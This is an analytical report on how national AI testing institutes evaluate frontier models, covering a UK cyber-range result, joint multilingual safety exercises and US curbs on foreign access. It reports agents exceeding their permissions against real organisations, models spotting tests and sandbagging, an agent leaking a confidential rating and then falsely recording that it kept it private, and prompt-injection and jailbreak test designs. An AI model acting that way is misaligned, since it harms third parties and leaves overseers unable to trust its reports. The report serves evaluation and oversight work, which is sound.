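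Of OpenAI's two newest flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 11, with a fault in the test equipment cutting short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours.

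Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence despite the small sample. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so this model very probably succeeds more than three times in four on this network under these conditions.

The test conditions need as much attention as the score. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance in public use. No security team was watching the network. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, although they still had no passwords. But the network had no cloud services and no employees to trick, so it offered fewer ways in than most real companies' networks do.

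*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability, since better tools or more time could only help them. But they could do worse against real companies, where defenders would try to stop the attack and nobody would have misconfigured the starting point in the attacker's favour. The next version of the range will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold, which should show how much the misconfiguration mattered.

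The builders of the purpose-built range knew of no way in, so the models could not succeed by recognising a familiar puzzle. The institute watched them form hypotheses, run experiments and make their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges and which a benchmark could not have shown. By contrast, two of the three groups of individual tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, could no longer measure improvement because GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on them. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but the British institute later saw the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and the head start surely helped. Even so, a government that had read only the earlier report would have underestimated the risk.

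Access to the model with its safeguards off was just as necessary. With them on, the model would most likely have refused early in each run, and the report would have measured OpenAI's safeguards rather than the model's capabilities.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's design, responded to the finding at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

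### Can an outsider find what the company missed?

Zero Energy is impressive, but it did not catch OpenAI out. The company had said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when the British report appeared. The report confirmed the rating, which is valuable when the alternative is to take a company's word for it. Middle powers hope for more than this from their institutes. The argument that an agency with no frontier lab at home could find a danger the company had overlooked goes like this:

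1. The agency can employ or borrow people who understand some risk better than the company's own testers do.
2. The company gives them enough access to use that knowledge.
3. They finish early enough for the company to act before release.
4. The model behaves in the test much as it would in real use.
5. So the agency can find a danger that the company missed, in time for it to matter.

An agency can do this work with a foreign lab, as the British institute does with OpenAI. Some of the institute's results look more like discoveries than Zero Energy does. In February 2026 it published an automated method for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended models. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked through other organisations' software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The UK government (2025) says the institute helps companies find and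 fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. Companies rarely say what they already knew, so it is hard to tell how many of these findings were new to them.

**Specialist staff.** A small agency is unlikely to understand language models better than OpenAI does, but it may well know more about nerve agents or power grids. Much of the expertise behind Zero Energy was this kind of specialist knowledge. The British institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. Australia's Signals Directorate could review an Australian range. Newcomers can also download Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and dozens of ready-made evaluations.

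An agency does not need a hundred people to begin. The British institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when it published its first technical results on hacking, chemistry and biology. Korea has about that many now. But the British institute had advantages in hiring, and had already recruited leaders from DeepMind by February 2024. The tests have also become harder since then, and some have become dangerous to run. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. During one of the British institute's own routine tests, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If that could happen to what the British government calls the largest state testing team in the world, a new institute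 should hire security engineers before it attempts anything similar. The staffing premise is plausible for one or two risks that a country already knows well, but much less plausible for all of them.

**Access.** This premise does not currently hold for Korea, which had early access to none of its 42 models. It holds for Britain up to the third rung with at least some companies, but only while those companies agree to it.

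**Time before release.** The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Twelve runs of median length would take nearly eight days in sequence, so the testers must have run several at once. They could finish in four days because the range, which had taken five months to build, already existed. An agency that starts designing its test when the model arrives will not finish before the release.

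Four days between the end of testing and publication also gives a company very little time to change a model, though it can still tighten the safeguards around the model. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter limits on risky cyber help and extra vetting for users who want more. It is unclear whether the British test influenced those limits. If the test had found a problem that required retraining, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch, and no agency in this group has the power to order a delay.

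**Models may recognise a test.** The British institute once placed an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators, and part of the team's recent research history. A model that can do this could also behave better because it knows testers are watching, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

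A model's awareness that it is being tested is a far bigger problem for reassuring results than for those that demonstrate a dangerous capability. A model can't fake breaking into a hardened network, so test awareness does little to weaken a result like Zero Energy's, provided someone has checked the logs for cheating. But when a model fails to help with a weapon, or declines a chance to deceive its operator, the tester has to ask whether it would do the same unobserved. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The upper rungs of the access ladder also help, since the model's reasoning may reveal that it suspects a test. A small agency working through the public interface has few ways to check for this, so it should put more trust in a test that finds a danger than in one that finds none.

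The argument therefore holds for an agency that has a ready-made test, deep knowledge of one risk and a company willing to cooperate. Britain has met these conditions in cybersecurity. Korea has the staff but needs access to models. Australia and Canada have not yet published a test that would show whether they meet the conditions.

### What testing after release can still do

Most of the models that middle powers can test today are already on the market. Developers can still change a hosted model's safeguards at any time, so a well-documented way to bypass them is worth reporting even months after launch.

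Local questions are another good reason to test models after release. Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment* compares five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and a small model built by Norway's National Library, on 36 scenarios from Norwegian society and public services. American labs are unlikely to examine how their chatbots handle questions about Norwegian welfare rules, but a Norwegian agency choosing a model needs to know. Institutes also run joint tests in several languages through their international network. This work needs only a public interface and people who know the country, so Australia or Canada could do it now.

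Open-weight models may be the most important case. A plan that the White House discussed with AI companies in August 2026 would give American government testers up to 30 days with the most capable closed models before release but exclude open-weight models, Money Today reports. Anyone can fully test an open-weight model from the day it is released. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

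Measurements like these let a government estimate roughly how much warning it has. If the gap held, an open model with the ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November 2026 would become free to download between March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that its figures can't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so the date is a planning assumption and could be well off. But an agency in Canberra or Ottawa could update the estimate with each new open model, without asking any company's permission. The estimate is most useful to the hospitals and power companies that have to fix their networks before such a model is released, because its developer can't recall the copies afterward.

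## Joint testing through the international network

An institute too small to test every risk could divide the work with institutes abroad. Australia, Canada and Korea belong to the international network that governments set up in 2024, partly to avoid duplicating each other's efforts. The network has published three joint testing exercises, and two members, Korea and Singapore, have since run another test together.

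### A forum of ten members

The Network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS reports that Germany and Italy had signed the founding document in Seoul and were candidates, but that the United States confirmed Kenya as the last member instead in September 2024. China is not a member, so the Network includes only one of the two countries whose companies build most frontier models.

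The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to a launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, the American institute became the first chair and members left the details of governance for discussion at the meeting. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a "forum". Its members "plan" to do research, run tests, give guidance and include other countries, and each of these four aims carries a qualification such as "as appropriate". No member has to run a test, share its results or act on anyone else's, and the Network has no authority over companies.

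Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports that members made governance decisions at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. In practice they seem to work by consensus. In February 2026, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a summary of the members' discussions, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The summary lists eight principles on which members agree, including that tests should consider different languages and cultures, and questions they had not settled, such as how flexible a template for test reports should be.

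In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Trade press coverage, such as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), noted the missing word. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name fits the Network's record fairly well, since the group had spent a year studying how to test models and had never declared one safe or unsafe.

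The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator at the same time. The same ten members were still listed when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They had just completed their first guidance document, on automated evaluation, which has the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, on its cover. They planned to work next on best practice for testing what AI agents can do.

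That plan doesn't mention a fourth joint exercise, and the Network now mainly produces guidance. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | Do institutes get the same score? | Do safeguards hold in other languages? Also hacking skill | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
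| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed agents, and two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, and two hacking benchmarks | 156 tasks per language, and two hacking benchmarks |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
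| Others known to have run models | None | Australia | Australia, France, Korea, European Union |

### The same test with different scores

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same set of school maths problems. Each team showed the model eight worked examples first and let it reason step by step. Singapore's first result was 89.9 percent, which differed by more than five points from the better of the other two institutes' results.

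The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's working and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, against 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for the United Kingdom. If the original scores had belonged to three different models, a buyer would have ranked one of them clearly last because of differences in how the teams ran the test.

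The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. This time the gap came from differences in method rather than a bug. The American institute got a higher score because it had let the model reason before answering and had spent longer improving its instructions. Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

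In *A Pilot Testing Exercise*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a trial of methods rather than a search for new safety results. It acknowledged that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested the safety of two open-weight models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The prompts were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, breaches of privacy and theft of intellectual property, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts.

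Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests on their own systems, to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. A third AI model graded the answers, then people who knew each language graded them, and the human grade counted when the two grades differed.

On the main measure, the share of answers that graders found safe and relevant, one model averaged 85.1 percent and the other 73.7 percent. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, though none by more than about 10 to 15 points. The models did worst on jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of them.

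The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones. The usual cause was an answer that began with a warning and then helped. For example, one prompt was about whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model's answer included legal and ethical concerns, but also an explanation that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because it still gave help.

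A smaller strand of the testing covered hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, and on an internal French benchmark, while Japan and Korea translated the material, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). France's contribution matters because developers can't have trained on an unpublished benchmark.

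### How large a gap has to be

Results like these are easy to over-read. Suppose an institute gives a model 200 harmful prompts in English and 200 in Korean, and the model refuses 80 percent of the English ones and 75 percent of the Korean ones. This difference does not by itself show that the safeguards are weaker in Korean.

The prompts are only a sample of all the harmful things people might ask, so another 200 would give a slightly different rate. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies between samples. For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For English that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, and for Korean it is 3.1 points.

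The gap between the languages is less certain than either rate because it combines the sampling error in both. Its standard error is √(2.8² + 3.1²), or about 4 points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the true gap could be anything from 13 points in favour of English to 3 points in favour of Korean. If the safeguards were equally good in both languages, chance would still produce a gap of 5 points or more over one time in five. The institute would need about 530 prompts per language for a 5-point gap to be statistically significant.

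This calculation treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. If they are translations of each other, the model will tend to fail on the same prompts in both languages, and an institute that compares them pair by pair can detect a somewhat smaller gap.

By this standard, the broad result of the second exercise holds up. With 699 prompts per language, the standard error of a gap is about 2 points, so chance does not explain a lag of 10 or 15. The results for single types of harm are much weaker. Vij and colleagues were surprised to find that, on privacy, English was about 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 points behind for the other. But with at most 148 privacy prompts per language, the standard error is nearly 5 points, and comparing English with the best of nine other languages exaggerates the gap. The 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, though the 14-point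 gap is harder to dismiss.

More prompts would fix only some of these problems. Most languages had few human graders, and the published results come from a single run in each language. If a grader is consistently too strict, the rate will be wrong no matter how many answers that person reads.

### Agents that leak, cheat and get stuck

The third exercise tested models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks, which members translated from English into eight other languages. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. A third group contained a trap, such as a list of messages to post online,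 one of which included a password. All the agent's tools were simulated.

One agent passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 percent. The other passed 14 to 35 percent and averaged 23 percent. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots.

The pass rates also reflect incompetence. In the tasks with a trap, an agent failed if it leaked the password, couldn't operate its tools, or refused an innocent request. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks failed during execution. A pass rate of 23 percent therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the other 77 percent of cases.

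The sample was small, too. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of around 40 percent, the pass rates for two languages have to differ by about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. Grading was also harder than before. The two AI graders' verdicts differed from human ones on 23 and 28 percent of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and for most languages they were too lenient.

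France tried a different model and simpler instructions for the grader. Korea found that varying the randomness of the agent's answers made no clear difference, and that larger models were usually safer. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests on two open-weight models. The models solved almost no extra tasks when the testers doubled the text allowed per attempt.

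UK AISI warned that this last result might not apply to more capable models. The warning was justified, since its other research found that higher limits did change how capable models appeared to be. Lessons about testing methods drawn from a weak model may be wrong for a strong one, which is a drawback for exercises whose stated purpose is to learn about those methods.

### Korea and Singapore compare notes

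Korea and Singapore studied data leaks further on their own. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gave a first account in January, and Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) published the full results in June in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The agents did ordinary office work, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds or booking flights, with confidential information in the files and no attackers involved.

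Each institute designed six of the twelve tasks and built its own testing system. Both then ran all twelve tasks ten times on each of the same three models, for 720 runs in total. They scored whether the agent did the job separately from whether it protected the data, which avoided the main weakness of the third exercise. They also recorded how often an agent never reached the point where it could have leaked anything, so that they would not mistake incompetence for caution.

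Between 15 and 58 percent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running them. Some agents did the task well but still leaked sensitive data. In one task, the agent had to copy software settings that contained passwords and access keys from a private repository to a public one. Two of the three models met every requirement for copying the settings, but no model kept all of the passwords and keys private in more than one run in ten.

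In another task, an agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the company's internal risk rating of the customer. It then sent the customer the rating and recorded that it had kept the rating confidential. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would have passed the agent.

Baek and colleagues emphasise that the two institutes got different scores and conclude that results are hard to reproduce on independently built systems, but the figures are somewhat more encouraging. The institutes' overall success rates can be compared for each model on each set of tasks, and in five of the six comparisons they were within 5 percentage points of each other. In the sixth, Model B on Singapore's tasks, Singapore found a success rate of 58 percent and Korea found 35 percent. With 60 runs at each institute, the standard error of that gap is about 9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely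 to explain it, even allowing for its being the largest of six gaps.

Almost all of this disagreement was about whether Model B had completed its task. The institutes agreed almost completely on whether it had kept the data safe, at 100 and 98 percent of runs. Two small teams working separately thus reached the same conclusion about a model's safety, which is the kind of result another government could reasonably rely on.

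### Languages and local knowledge

Supporters of middle-power institutes often say that these institutes contribute languages and knowledge of local law and customs that the frontier countries lack. Canada is a good test of this claim. Adan and colleagues record that Canada did the translation, grading and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise and for Farsi in the third. The Canadian government also lists Telugu among its contributions.

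The best evidence for the claim is a prompt designed to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. In its chapter of the report by Vij and colleagues, the Canadian team pointed out that Eliot died in 1965 and that his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016. Helping would not have broken Canadian law, so the prompt was useless as a test there. An evaluator in another country could easily have marked a legal answer as a failure.

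The same chapter shows that local context is hard to define. The team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It recommended that institutes account for such differences when they build the next test set. The team found no significant difference in safety between Cantonese and English, but with only 148 Cantonese prompts, it could have missed a gap of several points.

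In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which would be impolite. A grader who looks only for a flat "no" will therefore undercount refusals in those languages.

Language coverage alone is a weaker argument for joint testing. An American company can hire Farsi speakers, and academics have already built larger collections of multilingual prompts than the Network's. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists one with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and another that includes prompts written from scratch by speakers of twelve languages. Australia's main language contribution to the second exercise was Mandarin, and China, one of the two frontier countries, already has ample Mandarin expertise, though it is outside the Network.

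Knowledge of local crime and law is scarcer. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, fraud and impersonation that an American lab was unlikely to have written, but Singapore ran them on its own system and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues see a general pattern here, in which the leading institutes run the models and control the tools while others supply content. They also note that the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the people best placed to notice grading errors had the least control over the graders.

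Despite its wealth, Canada played a role closer to Kenya's than to Australia's. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, whereas Australia did so in two and Korea in one. They caution that the reports may be incomplete and that Canada may have preferred this role. Its researchers got plenty of practice in translation and grading but apparently little in running the tests, which is a gap for an institute that the government now expects to evaluate models itself.

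### What the labs learned

Sceptics can fairly object that frontier labs learned little from this work. The named models were all open-weight and already public. The exercises covered primary-school maths, advice on crime, careless handling of data and standard hacking puzzles, and left out biological weapons and loss of control. Vij and colleagues concede that developers may already know about some of the failures found in testing, but think the detailed examples could still help.

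The Network also made its safety results less useful to outsiders by hiding which model produced which results. In the second exercise, it named both models but called them A and B in the results, and in the third it didn't name them at all. The Korea–Singapore test did the same. This probably makes cooperation easier, since no company is embarrassed and no government has to defend a ranking. But a hospital can't use the results to choose between two products, and the developer of the worse model feels no public pressure to improve.

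Open-weight models had a practical advantage because members could test them without anyone's permission. A company that let the whole Network test an unreleased model would have to trust ten governments at once.

There is some evidence for the usual defence of the exercises, that they made the institutes' methods comparable. In the first exercise, the teams found and fixed a fault that would have misled anyone comparing the scores. For the hacking tests in the second, they agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand, which saved time later. But the methods are still not fully comparable. Korea and Singapore had both taken part in the earlier exercises and planned their own test closely together, yet their scores for the same model could still differ by 23 points. If two governments publish different scores for a model, officials should suspect the testing systems first.

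The exercises also trained people. Australia ran its first joint tests at least sixteen months before its institute opened, using researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, two private companies and the University of New South Wales, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). By the third exercise, Adan and colleagues estimate, the credited authors included 14 Australians, more than from any other member. Because Australia started from almost nothing, this training may have been the largest benefit.

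No developer is on record as changing a model because of a Network result or the test by Korea and Singapore. Some may have done so, since institutes can share findings privately and companies seldom explain why they adjusted a safeguard. Developers of open-weight models could correct only the next version. The Network could make its influence easier to judge by sending each developer the failures found in its models before publication, then publishing the reply or noting a refusal to answer.

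## Access to models and who can withdraw it

Members of the Network did not need permission to test open-weight models. To test a closed model before its release, or without its safeguards, an institute has to ask the developer. In 2026 it became clear that the developer's government can also refuse. *Access* here means this kind of permission, which the company or its government can withdraw. It differs from a right to examine a model, which an agency could enforce by fining a company that refused or taking it to court.

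The institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada and Korea have no such right. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters in the summer of 2026 that the British institute had early access to almost every frontier model. This access rested on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Narayan was willing to consider regulation if it ever became a better way to keep Britain informed about frontier models. About a month later, Anthropic released a model without showing it to the institute first.

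### What the agreements promise

Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2026, and the Australian Government (2026) published it the same day. One clause covers the country's AI Safety Institute. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. Other clauses cover university research, economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups and the public service. The memorandum doesn't mention evaluations or early access to models. It "is not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to future arrangements.

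Anthropic's own announcement describes broader cooperation than the memorandum does. In it, the company wrote that it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the institute and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It also compared the agreement to its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said early access had helped governments form an independent view. Someone who read only the announcement would reasonably expect Australian officials to see new models before the public does, while the memorandum alone would lead a reader to expect meetings rather than early access.

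Anthropic may have intended more than the officials chose to write down, or the announcement may have described a relationship that both sides hoped to have later. The institute didn't open until two months after the signing, so Anthropic had no partner for a joint evaluation at the time. In July, Charlton described the institute's first tests without naming any models, so it is unclear whether a joint evaluation has taken place. The A$3 million that Anthropic announced alongside the agreement isn't evidence of one, because it consists of credits for using Claude in medical research and computing courses.

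Australia can't enforce either document, but a company that promised joint evaluations in a public announcement would find it awkward to refuse one. The memorandum also lets the two sides make separate arrangements on particular subjects, which could include a promise of early access.

Korea's agreement with OpenAI, which the Korean institute and the company signed in June 2026 at ETRI's Seoul office, is more technical. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, they will share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and Korean society. They have yet to settle the specific tasks and timetable. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* notes that only the American, British and Japanese institutes had signed such agreements before.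 Neither account mentions testing before release, and in August the science ministry still had no channel for it. Two months is a short time, but so far the memorandum seems to have brought Korea advice about testing without access to new models.

Canada's federal government signed a memorandum with Cohere, a developer based in Toronto, in August 2025 to explore uses of AI in the public service. The US government has little power over a Canadian company, so access to Cohere's models would probably be the most secure that any of the three countries could get. However, researchers would learn the least from it about the most serious risks, because Cohere's models are well behind the frontier.

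Australia and Britain signed an agreement in May 2026, but both governments must still ask companies for models. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two will share research and testing methods, as well as information about new capabilities and risks. The British institute could in principle use the agreement to tell Australia what it had learned from an unreleased model, if the company that supplied the model agreed.

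Even the US government tests models by agreement. It reached deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and updated its memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its position on paper was much the same as Britain's, but its allies learned within six weeks that a government with jurisdiction over a company doesn't need a strong memorandum.

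### June: the order to cut off foreigners

Around the start of June, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most capable model. The US government ended that access less than two weeks later. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) conclude from this that much of the world depends on Washington's whims for frontier AI.

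On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive that covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not comply without disabling both models for every customer, including Americans.

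The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

In the weeks before the launch, the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards, along with the US government and private organisations. Anthropic cited those tests, which totalled thousands of hours, to defend the model, but they evidently did not persuade officials in Washington. Anthropic mentioned no exception for safety testers in the order, so British staff who had just examined the safeguards would have lost access to the model along with everyone else.

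The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after its own review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access had been cut off for 18 days.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Winter-Levy writes that the government "barred" the public release, whereas Axios describes a request. The difference mattered little in practice, because OpenAI held the model back until the administration relented.

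The administration kept a role in deciding access after lifting the restrictions. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials were determining which organisations could use new models early, although the White House described the arrangement as voluntary.

### September: Britain has to wait

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had not given the model to the institute, which was a first for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add other organisations, in the US and abroad,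 as quickly as possible.

In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking risk was at least as worrying as that of Mythos 5.1, so American policy can't have been a simple ban on British testing at that point. US agencies may have finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1, or Anthropic, after its experience in June, may have been more cautious than OpenAI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the omission led to fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

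The British institute could still examine Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but only with the safeguards on. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 was on general sale and is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request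 also covered these models.

This time officials explained that they wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A model that can find unknown software flaws will probably find some in government networks, and a government would want to fix those before anyone else learns of them. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and Britain doesn't know what to fix while it waits for the models.

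A senior official also told Politico that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Narayan's account of nearly universal early access, unless American testers had usually gone first and nobody in London had noticed a delay. An informal order of testing may have existed for some time and become a problem only when the American review slowed.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days by 11 October, and there is no sign that the institute got access to it before then.

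### Why access came back

The US government has given no public reason for the reversal. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Reuters saw a softer attitude to international safety work, and noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents.

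The only specific explanation comes from the British side. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. This is second-hand, and a minister's supporters have reason to credit the minister. The request may instead have lapsed simply because US agencies completed their reviews.

Access did return, since the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. It is less clear whether Britain now receives models at the same time as American agencies or only after them. The White House plan from August gave American testers up to 30 days. If a company releases a model as soon as that period ends, a partner that has to wait for the Americans to finish gets no time to test it before release, even though nobody has formally refused it access. The British institute had four days with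 GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with either arrangement.

### Does skill earn access?

Middle-power governments have an attractive argument for funding evaluation first and worrying about access later. A skilled outside tester finds flaws in a lab's model and makes the lab's safety claims more believable, so the lab will want to share its models early. Nothing prevents it from doing so, and it can't easily get the same service from someone else. A government that builds a good testing team will therefore be given models, and will keep getting them.

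Good evidence supports the claim that labs benefit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Anthropic also used the institute's work on Fable when it had to defend the model publicly, which suggests that it valued the institute's tests.

It is less certain that a lab that benefits will share its models early. Korea's institute had tested dozens of models, none of which companies had shown it in advance. Japan's institute is about the same size, yet Anthropic lists Japan, together with the United States and Britain, as a place where early access has been useful. Because that statement covers all three countries at once, it doesn't prove that Japanese testers have had an unreleased model. If they have, something besides skill must explain the difference, and Japan's earlier agreements with both companies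 are an obvious candidate.

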